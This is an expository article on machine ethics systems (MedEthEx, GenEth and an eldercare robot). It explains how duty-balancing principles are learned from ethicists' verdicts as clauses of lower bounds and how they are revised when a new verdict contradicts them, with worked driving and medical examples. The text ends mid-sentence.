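# How machine ethics systems revise duty-balancing rules when an expert verdict contradicts them

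## Duties, cases and ethical principles as numbers

Researchers in machine ethics, a field of artificial intelligence, try to make the behaviour of machines, rather than of their users, ethically acceptable. In the mid-2000s, the computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson began developing an approach in which ethicists judge a few concrete dilemmas and a program searches for a general rule that reproduces their judgments. The rule is a short logical formula over whole numbers. This is a crude model of moral thinking, but it is simple enough that readers can work out by hand how the rule changes when a new verdict contradicts it.

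### Ross's duties and the gap between them

The numbers measure how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. This notion of duty comes from W. D. Ross (1877–1971), a Scottish philosopher who thought the leading theories of right action were too simple. Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises, admit no exceptions. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that there is only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross (1930) disagreed with both views in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, where he described someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up. Ross held that the person still has a duty to keep the promise, but that breaking it is right because the duty to relieve distress is more pressing in those circumstances.

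Ross called duties of this kind *prima facie* duties. Each is a consideration that would settle what one ought to do if no other morally significant consideration were present. He apologised for the Latin, which suggests a first impression that may prove false, whereas he meant an objective fact about the situation. His list, which he did not claim was final, has seven entries:

- fidelity (keeping promises)
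- reparation (making up for one's own wrongs)
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence (doing good to others)
- self-improvement
- non-maleficence (not harming others)

Ross later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, which leaves five.

Ross held that the duty not to harm people is more stringent than the duty to help them. He also held that if keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, the extra unit does not justify breaking it, though a much larger surplus might. He did not say how much larger, and he thought no formula could supply the answer, because there is "no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that an act is right on the whole. He compared the judgment to deciding whether a poem is beautiful when some of its qualities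 are beautiful and others are not.

Critics considered Ross's theory unfinished. Rawls complained in 1971 that a view with many principles and no account of how to weigh them is "half a conception". In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (2009), Anderson and Anderson give the example of someone who has promised to clean their elderly parents' gutters today when a friend to whom they owe a favour calls because her car has broken down. Fidelity, beneficence and gratitude all apply, and Ross's only advice is to consult intuition. People may have no intuition about the case, or may have the one that suits them, and a machine needs more definite guidance.

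### Learning the answer from verdicts

*An Approach to Computing Ethics*, by Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), proposed deriving the missing procedure from experts' verdicts. They have a program abstract a rule from dilemmas on which ethicists agree, then test the rule on further dilemmas and refine it where it departs from the ethicists' view. They modeled this on John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, a method that works back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

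The paper they cite, Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), predates the name "reflective equilibrium". In it, Rawls asked for principles that a competent person could apply to a set of cases to reach the same verdicts that competent judges had already reached without them. The only evidence that counts against such principles is a considered judgment on a specific case where they yield no verdict or one inconsistent with that judgment. The programs use almost the same test, but they accept judgments on hypothetical cases, such as the invented driving dilemmas below, which Rawls excluded. In the mature method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it, judgments and principles are mutually adjusted, so a judgment may give way to a principle. The learning step in these programs changes only the principle. If a verdict was a mistake,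 a human has to notice and edit the case.

Ross would probably not have accepted the general project of representing duties as numbers, because he held that the rightness of an act depends on its whole nature and not on any one element of it. The Andersons do not have to refute him, because they only need the verdicts in one narrow type of dilemma to be regular enough that a few coarsely measured duties account for them. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) hold that a machine should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

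### From actions to cases

The ethicist first gives each action a whole number for every duty. This number, the degree of satisfaction, is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates the duty and zero if the duty isn't involved. MedEthEx (2006) used a scale from −2 to +2. Each duty is to maximize or minimize an ethically relevant feature, such as harm or respect for autonomy. If the duty is to minimize the feature, the degree of satisfaction is the degree of the feature with its sign reversed.

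Anderson and Anderson score a case in which a patient refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The drug would probably prevent complications, though not severe ones, and he understands the consequences of refusing. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change his mind. They score accepting as (−1, −1, 2) and trying again as (1, 1, −1), where the numbers stand for non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, in that order. They report that medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

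A duty differential is the degree to which the first action satisfies a duty minus the degree to which the second does. With acceptance as the first action, the three differentials are (−2, −2, 3). Because acceptance is also the preferred action, this list is a positive case, which subtracts the rejected action's values from the preferred action's. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and gives the negative case, (2, 2, −3). Each verdict therefore supplies one training example that the rule must accept and one that it must reject. The negative example is needed to exclude rules that accept every case.

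If both actions violate a duty equally badly, the differential is zero, as it would be if the duty had no bearing on the dilemma. The program learns only from these differentials, so it cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Clauses and principles

The learned rule is called a principle. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, define it in terms of lower bounds, and in slightly simplified notation the definition is:

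p(a₁, a₂) is true if there is at least one clause j such that Δdᵢ ≥ vᵢⱼ for every duty i.

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂, Δdᵢ is the differential on duty i, and vᵢⱼ is the lower bound that clause j sets on that differential. A clause is a set of lower bounds, one for each duty, and a case has to meet all of them. A principle is a list of clauses joined by "or", so meeting one clause is enough. A bound at the bottom of the scale excludes nothing, so that duty has no effect on whether a case meets the clause.

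A clause covers a case when the case meets all its bounds, and a principle covers a case when at least one of its clauses does. For example, suppose a clause requires an autonomy differential of at least 2 and leaves the other two bounds at their lowest values. It covers the antibiotic case, where the autonomy differential is 3, but not the negative case, where it is −3.

A principle is complete if it covers every positive training case, and consistent if it covers no negative one. The one-clause principle just described is both, for a training set of one verdict. Anderson and colleagues use these terms in a much stronger sense when they list the virtues of an ethical theory. There, completeness means that the theory determines how to act in any dilemma, and consistency means that it never classifies the same act as both right and wrong. A principle that is complete and consistent on its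 training cases can still give no verdict, or two opposite ones, on the next case.

Inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that represents both its data and its results as logical rules, finds such principles. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) describes a task in which the user supplies positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, and the system searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, entail as many of the positive examples and as few of the negative ones as possible. Bottom-up systems start from a rule that is too specific and generalize it, while top-down systems start from one that is too general and specialize it. GenEth, the later of the Andersons' two learning programs, works top-down. It begins with a principle that covers every case and raises lower bounds until the principle covers no negative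 cases. If this also excludes some positive cases, it adds clauses to cover them. The technique can work from very few examples, which matters because agreed verdicts are scarce in this domain, and it produces rules that people can read, which matters because a machine may have to justify what it did.

### The running example: should the car take control?

GenEth's published example is a dilemma in assisted driving: whether the car's automated control should take over when the driver is speeding, not staying in lane, or about to hit something. Each of the five duties is to maximize one of the following: prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for driver autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons. The differentials below follow that order.

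| Case | Situation | Preferred action | Positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An object lies ahead and the driver moves into another lane, which is clear | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver has been going in and out of the lane, with no objects discernible ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
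| 4 | The driver, alone, starts to brake for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver is greatly exceeding the speed limit with no discernible excuse | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | A person is in front of the car, the driver can't change lanes and has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

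The scores in Case 4 are the least obvious. If the car braked suddenly, the vehicle behind would hit it, and the scores make sense on the assumption that hitting the hay is the lesser evil.

| | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm to persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take control | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Do not take control | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Differential | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

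The difference between the two actions is 1 for collision (−1 minus −2) and 4 for harm to persons (2 minus −2). Neither action affects the duties concerning the lane or the speed limit. The −2 for autonomy is there because taking control somewhat reduces the driver's autonomy.

In the six cases, the autonomy column is 2 whenever the ethicist leaves the driver in control and −2 whenever the ethicist does not, because taking control always scores −1 on that duty and leaving the driver alone always scores 1. The reasons for overriding the driver must therefore come from the other four columns. For example, the drivers in cases 3 and 5 are both speeding but the verdicts are opposite. The driver in case 3 has a passenger to get to hospital, and the driver in case 5 is further over the limit.

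Some of the scores are debatable. The driver in Case 6 is about to run into a person, yet the differential on harm is 2, half the value for the hay bale in Case 4, and the differential on collision is 0. Anderson and Anderson give no reason for this. The program cannot check the scores because they are its input, so any oddity in them carries over into the principle.

The six driving cases are also too few to show that clauses are necessary. The obvious alternative is to give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted values. The Andersons and Armen rejected this as not expressive enough, and a calculation from the four verdicts that trained MedEthEx supports them, since no set of weights reproduces all four. But fixed weights do fit the driving cases, from which GenEth learned a principle of five clauses. Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2, in the order of the table, give the preferred action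 a positive total in all six (again a calculation from the published numbers).

### The systems and their dates

The team's first program of this kind, Jeremy, involved no learning. It implemented Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism by multiplying estimates of pleasure by their likelihood and adding up the results. MedEthEx, which followed in 2006, advises a health care worker whose competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. Its principle came from training on four of the 18 possible cases. EthEl, which the Andersons described in 2007, uses the same principle to decide when to remind a patient to take a drug and when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer, such as the patient's doctor.

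GenEth (2014) is more general than MedEthEx, which had a fixed set of duties and a fixed scale. GenEth starts with neither and builds both case by case, in dialogue with an ethicist. Case 4 above, for instance, required it to widen the scale for collision and for harm from ±1 to ±2. The Andersons used it in four domains: medication reminding, treatment reconsideration, search and rescue, and assisted driving. To evaluate it, they put 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched the system's in 123 of 140 instances (about 88%). This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because 60% of the questions were training cases and one of the five was the project's own ethicist.

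The last system in the series is a robot. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) used a learned principle to control both a simulated and a physical version. A poster by the Andersons, *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, lists seven duties for such a robot, including honouring commitments, staying ready for use ("readiness") and minimizing harm. The robot uses the principle to compare its possible actions in pairs, sorts them by ethical preference and performs the highest-ranked one.

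All of these are research prototypes. As of December 2026, none appears to have become a product used in a hospital, a home or a car, and the Andersons do not appear to have published a successor to the eldercare robot. Other groups now work on the problem with other methods. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, presents an algorithm that advises on a range of moral dilemmas in medical institutions, a purpose close to that of MedEthEx. Researchers also still use eldercare robots to test designs, including some that start from virtues of character instead of duties.

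## What a clause of lower bounds says

The principle for the Andersons' eldercare robot has ten clauses over seven duties. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, list all ten. Written out in full, the formula for such a principle is an "or" of "and"s:

p(a₁, a₂) is true if

(Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ and … and Δdₖ ≥ vₖ₁)
or …
or (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ₘ and … and Δdₖ ≥ vₖₘ)

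Here k is the number of duties, m is the number of clauses, and each pair of brackets holds one clause.

### Reading the bounds

A positive bound sets the minimum advantage the first action must have over the second on a duty. If the bound on harm is 1, the first action must do at least one step better on that duty. With a bound of zero, it may not do worse. A negative bound limits how much worse it may do, so −2 allows a loss of up to two steps. A bound at the bottom of the scale allows any loss on that duty.

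One of the robot's clauses contains all four kinds. Suppose a patient's medication is due, and the robot has already reminded the patient, who refused it. The robot could warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, or it could return to its waiting position.

| | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good to patient | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
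| Go back | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differential | 0 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Lower bound | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

Every differential meets its bound, so the clause ranks warning above going back. The clause ranks one action above another if the first is at least one step better on avoiding harm, no worse at preventing long immobility, at most one step worse on commitments and at most two steps worse on the patient's good. Here the warning is exactly two steps worse on the patient's good. Readiness, non-interaction and autonomy make no difference, so the clause would still rank the warning first if it violated autonomy as badly as the scale allows.

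MedEthEx has only three duties, so its whole principle fits in a small table. Anderson and colleagues trained it on four refusals of treatment and obtained one clause for each. The numbers stand for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Case | What the patient refuses, and why | Preferred action | Positive case | Bounds of the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An antibiotic for an infection likely to kill him, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) | (−4, −4, 3) |
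| 2 | A drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | (0, −2, 2) | (−1, −3, −1) |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | (2, 2, −2) | (1, −4, −2) |
| 4 | Simple, safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, out of what the doctor believes is depression | Try again | (0, 4, −2) | (−4, 3, −2) |

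The first clause supports accepting any fully autonomous refusal, even if the patient will die, because only a fully autonomous refusal produces an autonomy differential of 3. The last two clauses support trying again only when something has compromised the patient's decision, because trying again after a fully autonomous refusal scores −3 on autonomy, which is below their bound of −2. As Anderson and colleagues put it, a health care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of non-maleficence or a severe violation of beneficence.

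### Corner regions

With three duties, each case is a point in three-dimensional space. MedEthEx's differentials run from −4 to 4, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 points. A clause covers a box with its lowest corner at the bounds and its opposite corner always at (4, 4, 4), where every duty favours the first action as strongly as possible. The third clause, for instance, covers every point whose coordinates are at least 1, −4 and −2 respectively. A principle is the union of such boxes. The boxes differ in how far down they reach in each direction, so the lower surface of the union looks like an irregular staircase.

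The four boxes contain 162, 288, 252 and 126 points. They overlap heavily, and their union, calculated from the published bounds, contains 440 of the 729 points. Swapping the two actions reflects a point through the origin, so a region with more than half the points must contain some points along with their reflections. One is (2, −4, 0), where the first action is somewhat less harmful, the second does far more good and autonomy doesn't differ. The third clause covers this point and the fourth covers its reflection. When two clauses support opposite actions, Liao and colleagues treat neither action as preferable. MedEthEx's dilemma never produces this point, because accepting and challenging a refusal always differ on autonomy.

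### The assumption that more is never worse

Because its clauses set no upper bounds, a principle of this form is monotone, meaning that if it covers a case, it also covers any case with equal or higher differentials on every duty. The first case meets all the lower bounds of some clause, so the second meets them too.

Anderson and colleagues call this a commonsense inference, and in most dilemmas it is hard to dispute. If a small reduction in harm justifies overriding a patient's wishes, a larger reduction should too, other things being equal. But monotonicity supports only part of what the learned clauses cover. The first clause has the same bounds as its training case, so it covers only what the inference supports. The other three accept values lower than those in their training cases. Case 2 has an autonomy differential of 2, for example, but its clause accepts any value down to −1. Anderson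 and colleagues describe this extra coverage as somewhat speculative. The program assumes the cases in it are positive until it receives evidence to the contrary.

The form assumes only monotonicity. On a finite scale, a monotone set of cases consists of every case that equals or exceeds at least one of the set's lowest points on every duty, so a list with one clause for each lowest point describes the set exactly. A complete and consistent principle therefore exists for a set of verdicts unless a negative case equals or exceeds a positive one on every duty. If there is no such pair, one clause for each positive case is enough, with the case's own differentials as the lower bounds.

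Negative cases are positive cases with the signs reversed, so one can quickly check whether verdicts are compatible by adding any two positive cases, or a case to itself, and seeing whether at least one duty is above zero in the sum. If none is, the verdicts clash and no list of clauses can satisfy both. MedEthEx's cases 1 and 3 add up to (−2, −2, 1), so they are compatible, as are all the other pairs.

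### The earlier "favors" predicate

Not every version of the system was monotone. In a conference paper of 2006, *MedEthEx: A Prototype Medical Ethics Advisor*, the same three researchers built clauses from a condition called "favors", which comes in two kinds. If a duty favours the first action, its differential must be at least R, which is the same as a positive lower bound. If a duty favours the second action, the first action's loss must lie between 0 and R:

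0 ≤ −Δd ≤ R

The upper limit on the loss works like a negative lower bound, but the lower limit of zero does not, because it requires the first action to be no better than the second on that duty.

A clause might require an advantage of at least 1 on non-maleficence and allow a loss of up to 2 on autonomy, which the later form expresses as lower bounds of 1 and −2. An action that is better by 2 on non-maleficence and by 1 on autonomy meets both bounds, so the later form covers it. Under "favors", its loss on autonomy is −1, which lies outside the band from 0 to 2, so the clause rejects the action for being better on a second duty. The clause would accept an action with the same advantage on non-maleficence but a loss of up to 2 on autonomy.

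Another clause might still cover the rejected action, so the principle as a whole may still give the right verdict. The flaw has no effect within MedEthEx's dilemma, because accepting a refusal is always better on autonomy and never better on the other two duties, so an expected loss never turns out to be a gain. It could matter in a domain like driving, where a duty can favour either action. The later form avoids the problem by removing the lower limit on the loss, which turns the band into an open-ended region.

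### Features that change sides

Monotonicity requires each duty to count in the same direction in every case, but moral particularists deny that moral considerations always do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines particularism as the view that whether an action is right depends on how the relevant features combine in context, and that principles play no part in determining it. The main motive for the view is that principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions of their own.

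The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes Ross as apparently a generalist about prima facie duties, which always count the same way, and a particularist about overall duty. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, goes further and holds that the same feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another. The learned principles differ from both views because they fix the direction of each duty and add a rule for resolving conflicts.

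Pleasure is the standard example of a feature that counts for an action in some cases and against it in others. Suppose a system has a duty to maximize pleasure, and in each of two dilemmas the actions differ by 1 on pleasure and by nothing else the system records. In the first dilemma, the extra pleasure is a concertgoer's, and the experts prefer the action that produces it. In the second, it is a bully's pleasure at humiliating someone, and they prefer the other action. The two positive cases have pleasure differentials of 1 and −1, which add up to zero, so no set of clauses can fit both verdicts.

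Anderson and Anderson, GenEth's designers, reply that if two cases have the same features to the same degrees, an action cannot be right in one while its counterpart is wrong in the other. If both verdicts are correct, the description of the cases must be incomplete. Either one case has a feature that the other lacks, or a feature is present to a greater degree than the current scale can record. The ethicist then adds the feature or widens the scale. In the bully's case, the obvious addition is a duty to minimize humiliation, which removes the contradiction.

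Dancy could object that, even if its verdict is right, the revised system still wrongly counts the bully's pleasure as a point in favour of the humiliation, though one that a weightier duty defeats. On his view, the pleasure is no point in favour at all. The ethicist could answer by splitting the duty into one for innocent pleasure and one for malicious pleasure, each with a fixed direction. Either repair is enough for a program that only has to return the right verdict.

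A more practical worry is that the reply can never fail. Any two situations differ in some respect, so there is always another feature to add, and a system that added one for every verdict that contradicted it would end up with a catalogue of cases instead of a principle. Whether that happens has to be tested in each domain. In the driving example, the list of duties grew from three to five with the third case and stayed at five for the remaining three cases, which are too few to settle the question.

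The scores also account for some of the context before learning begins. MedEthEx gives 2 for complying with a fully autonomous refusal, but only 1 if the refusal rests on, say, a false rumour. Anderson and Anderson treat time and probability similarly, as "meta-features" that alter the value of a feature and may not belong in the principle itself.

### Why fixed weights cannot fit the medical cases

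Fixed weights, the alternative that the team rejected, would favour the first action whenever the weighted differentials add up to more than zero. The GenEth paper says that the team had proved formally that such weights are not enough, and the four medical cases are sufficient for a short proof, calculated here from the published scores. Let n, b and a be the weights of non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. For the preferred action to come out ahead in each case, the weights must satisfy:

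- Case 1: 3a > 4n + 4b
- Case 2: 2a > 2b, so a > b
- Case 3: 2n + 2b > 2a, so n + b > a
- Case 4: 4b > 2a, so 2b > a

Multiplying the third inequality by four gives 4n + 4b > 4a. Together with the first, this gives 3a > 4a, so a must be negative. But a > b and 2b > a give 2a > 2b > a, so a must be positive. No weights, even negative ones, satisfy all four inequalities. Adding two copies of Case 1, two of Case 2, four of Case 3 and one of Case 4 shows the same contradiction. The sum is (0, 0, 0), so its weighted total is zero for any weights, but it should be positive because each case's total must be positive.

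This also shows how much more demanding weights are than clauses, which fail only if two verdicts clash directly. Weights can fail even when every pair of verdicts is compatible, as happens here.

The trouble comes mostly from Cases 1 and 3. In Case 1, an autonomy differential of 3 has to outweigh the worst possible losses on both other duties, but in Case 3 a differential of 2 has to be outweighed by losses half that size. The experts evidently see a large gap between a fully autonomous decision and a compromised one, while the scale puts them one step apart.

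A defender of weights could therefore blame the scale. If complying with a fully autonomous refusal scored 4 instead of 2, the autonomy differential in Case 1 would be 5, and weights of 5, 6 and 10 for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy would reproduce all four verdicts. This objection is fair, and it limits the proof to these scores rather than weighing in general. But the ethicist would have to know how far apart to place the two levels before the program had learned anything, and that distance is a good part of what the program is supposed to find out. The learned clauses would give the same four verdicts with either score.

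Weights have the advantage of being compact. On a finite scale, clauses can reproduce any rule with non-negative weights, because such a rule is monotone, but doing so may take many clauses. For example, a rule that weights three duties equally needs only three numbers, while reproducing it exactly over MedEthEx's 729 points would take 60 clauses.

Some later papers wrongly describe these systems as using weights. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, write that MedEthEx and EthEl assign a weight to each duty and choose the action with the greatest weighted sum, and *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) gives the same account. The original article explicitly rejects linear weights and describes a program that checks whether one action satisfies the learned clauses when compared with another.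 A weighted sum could not have returned the verdicts on which MedEthEx trained. The mistake may come from W.D., an earlier program that the same team named after Ross. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) attributes the weighted sum to W.D. and describes MedEthEx separately, as a system with a module trained by experts.

### Revising weights and revising clauses

Machine ethics researchers have since returned to weights in a richer form. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) represents a dilemma as a network of reasons for and against each option. Other facts can change a reason's weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it, as when someone releases you from a promise. In this model, the right option is the one with the best balance of reasons.

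This handles some of the context dependence that particularists stress, and GenEth, which treats all its features alike, has no equivalent. But a reason's weight can fall to zero and no lower, so a feature that counts for an action in one case and against it in another has to be entered as a second reason, much as GenEth would add a second duty.

A genetic algorithm estimates the weights. It starts with ten lists of weights, setting every weight to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and scores each list by the number of training cases it gets right. In each of 100 generations, it keeps the best lists, replaces 40% of the total with combinations of them, and occasionally changes a weight at random.

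Alcaraz and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial cases generated from weights they had chosen themselves. With 200 training cases and 50 considerations, it gave the right answer on about 90% of new cases. Part of that accuracy comes from the network, which the algorithm is given in advance, since leaving every weight at 2.5 already gave between 62% and 73%. The test used no ethicists' verdicts, so its figures can't be compared with GenEth's.

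The scoring rule matters most for revision because GenEth must fit every verdict, whereas the genetic algorithm only counts how many it fits. A new verdict adds at most one point to a list's score, so a list that fits it but misses two others scores lower than one that misses only the new verdict. This makes the method robust to noise, and accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher when each training answer had a 40% chance of being replaced with a random one. It also means that an expert who corrects the system on a single important case cannot be sure the correction will take effect.

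With weights, correcting one verdict can also change others. Suppose a weighted version of MedEthEx has been trained on only cases 2, 3 and 4, and has weights of 2, 2 and 3 for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, which fit all three. When case 1 is added, its total is −8 − 8 + 9 = −7, which has the wrong sign. Raising the weight of autonomy to 6 corrects it, but the totals for cases 3 and 4 both drop to −4, so the system now gives the wrong answer about the chemotherapy and the facial surgery. With clauses, adding (−4, −4, 3) is enough to correct case 1. The new clause covers only cases with an autonomy differential of at least 3, so it doesn't change the other three verdicts.

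Raising a bound has an equally limited effect. If the third clause required an advantage of 2 on non-maleficence instead of 1, it would lose 63 of its 252 points. The other clauses already cover 52 of those, so the principle as a whole would lose 11. Changing the weight of non-maleficence, by contrast, shifts the total at all 648 points where that duty's differential isn't zero, although the verdict changes only at those close to the balance point. Raising a bound has this limited effect only if the other clauses stay fixed. GenEth doesn't keep them fixed, because it restarts from the most general principle and raises the bounds again when a new case comes in.

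## When an expert verdict contradicts the principle

For each new verdict, the program checks that the principle covers the positive case and does not cover its reverse, the negative case. For the patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, the positive case is (−4, −4, 3) and the negative case is (4, 4, −3).

### Two tests, four outcomes

A principle can pass one test and fail the other, because one clause may cover the positive case while another covers the reverse. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

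| Outcome | Covers the positive case? | Covers the reverse? | What the principle recommends | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Yes | No | The action the expert prefers | None |
| Wrong | No | Yes | The action the expert rejects | Generalization and specialization |
| Silent | No | No | Nothing | Generalization only |
| Tied | Yes | Yes | Both actions equally | Specialization only |

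A case with any outcome except "right" is a counterexample. The last column follows from what the two kinds of repair can do. Generalization only adds cases, so it can't remove a reverse that the principle already covers, and specialization only removes cases, so it can't pick up a positive case that the principle misses. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) uses the same fact to speed up inductive logic programming. If a candidate set of rules covers a negative example, the system discards all generalizations of it without testing them, and if the set misses a positive example, it discards all specializations.

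To correct a wrong outcome, the program must specialize the principle until it no longer covers the reverse and also generalize it to cover the positive case. If the program only specializes, the principle becomes silent on the case, and if it only generalizes, the principle becomes tied because it covers both the positive case and its reverse.

### The outcomes in the published cases

Case 3 of the driving example, in which the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, agrees with the principle that GenEth had learned from Cases 1 and 2. The first of that principle's two clauses required differentials of at least −1 on both staying in lane and autonomy, and the second required at least 1 on staying in lane. The positive case, (0, 0, 2, −2, 2), meets the first clause. The reverse, (0, 0, −2, 2, −2), fails both clauses, the first on autonomy and the second on staying in lane. GenEth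 therefore kept the same principle.

The principle gave the right answer for a weak reason, though. Neither clause set any bound on speeding or on harm to persons, so the principle would have left any speeding driver in control as long as taking over made no difference to staying in lane. It would have done the same in Case 5, where the driver has no excuse and the ethicist wanted the car to take control.

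Case 6 shows a wrong outcome with more at stake. A person is in front of the car, and the driver has not begun to brake. The principle that Anderson and Anderson report for Cases 1 to 4 prefers the first action if it meets any of these clauses:

- staying in lane ≥ 1
- staying in lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1 and harm to persons ≥ −3
- prevention of collision ≥ 1

The ethicist wants the car to take control, which gives the positive case (0, 0, −2, 0, 2). This case fails the first and third clauses because the actions don't differ on lane or collision, and it fails the second because of autonomy. The reverse case, (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), meets the second clause, so the principle would leave the driver in control.

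The fault lies in the bound of −3 on harm. Case 4, the bale of hay, had a harm differential of 4, so a bound of −3 was just enough to exclude its reverse. But the same bound accepts an action that is up to three steps worse on harm, and in Case 6 leaving the driver in control is only two steps worse. The principle learned from all six cases contains both repairs. The corresponding clause now has a bound of −1 on harm, which excludes the reverse, and a new clause accepts any action that is at least one step better on harm, which covers the positive case. (GenEth had also seen Case 5 by the time it reached Case 6, so this comparison skips a step.)

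In the driving example, the contradictions are usually wrong outcomes. Case 2 contradicts the principle learned from Case 1, and Case 4 contradicts the one learned from Cases 1 to 3, in the same way as Case 6. GenEth had learned from the first verdict to favour the driver's autonomy whatever the other duties were, so each new reason for taking control had to overturn the principle's existing recommendation.

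MedEthEx would have no recommendation for its third case if it had only the first two of its published clauses, (−4, −4, 3) and (−1, −3, −1). In this case, a patient refuses chemotherapy and the expert would try again. The positive case, (2, 2, −2), is too low on autonomy for either clause. The reverse, (−2, −2, 2), is too low on autonomy for the first clause and on non-maleficence for the second. The program therefore needs only to generalize its principle, and the published version does so with a third clause, (1, −4, −2).

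This example is a reconstruction, because the two clauses come from the finished principle. The second clause needs its bound of −1 on non-maleficence only to exclude the reverse of Case 3. A program given only the first two verdicts might have set that bound lower, and the clause would then have covered the reverse case and produced a wrong verdict instead of no verdict.

The six-case driving principle produces a tie when taking control is one step better on preventing a collision, two steps worse on autonomy and no different on anything else, as might happen when a driver is about to scrape an empty parked car at low speed. Taking control has differentials of (1, 0, −2, 0, 0), which meet the clause that requires at least 1 on collision. Leaving the driver in control has differentials of (−1, 0, 2, 0, 0), which meet the clause that requires at least −1 on lane, autonomy, speed limit and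 harm and sets no minimum on collision.

Specialization alone would break the tie, whichever verdict the expert gives. If the expert wants the car to take control, the program has to stop covering (−1, 0, 2, 0, 0), for instance by adding a bound of 0 on collision to the second of those clauses. If the expert wants to leave the driver in control, the program has to tighten the collision clause instead. Raising a bound might exclude an older positive case, which would then need its own generalization.

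### What a tie means

GenEth starts with a principle that, as Anderson and Anderson put it, treats all actions as equally preferable, so the first expert verdict in any domain concerns two actions that the principle ranks equally. A principle with no clauses would instead give no result for any pair of actions.

A tie can look to a user like a case where the principle gives no answer, since neither singles out an action. According to Anderson and colleagues, MedEthEx looks for an action that supersedes all the others and recommends it if there is one. In a tie between two actions, each supersedes the other, so both pass that test. Unless the program checks for this, it will recommend whichever action it tries first.

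Liao and colleagues read a clause as establishing that the first of two actions is ethically preferable or equal to the second. When two different clauses support opposite actions, they treat neither action as preferable and say the principle offers no ethical justification for choosing between them. Their account also allows for several solutions, one for each action that can come first in an ordering. Anderson and Anderson conclude in their 2015 paper that when several actions tie as most preferable, a system may choose any of them.

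Although the definition mentions two different clauses, a single clause can produce a tie if none of its bounds is positive. One of the robot's ten clauses allows a loss of one step on readiness and no loss on any other duty. If two actions differ only by one step on readiness, this clause covers the comparison in both directions, so the actions tie even though one is better on readiness.

Ties of this kind also interfere with sorting. Suppose three actions score 1, 0 and −1 on readiness and are otherwise identical. A calculation from the robot's published clauses shows that the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, yet the first is preferable to the third. These actions therefore can't be divided into ranked groups of equals, although Anderson and Anderson describe the principle as defining a transitive relation that divides actions this way. A sorting routine that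 compared only neighbours could even accept the order third, second, first, which puts the least ready action at the top.

A more basic reason not to read a tie as a finding that two actions are equally good is that every training case has to name a preferred action, so an expert cannot tell the program that neither is better. Ties in a learned principle therefore arise because no verdict has yet forced its bounds upwards. "No ethical justification to choose" accurately describes the principle's output, but an expert who looked at the same pair might have a clear preference. That matters little if a robot is choosing between two harmless tasks, but it matters more for a car with a person in front of it, and half-repairing the principle for Case 6 would produce such a tie.

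### When no change of bounds will help

Sometimes no set of bounds satisfies all the verdicts. Adding positive cases together shows when this happens: a complete and consistent principle exists if and only if no two of them, including a case paired with itself, add up to a list with no positive entry. In symbols, positive cases p and q clash when, for every duty i,

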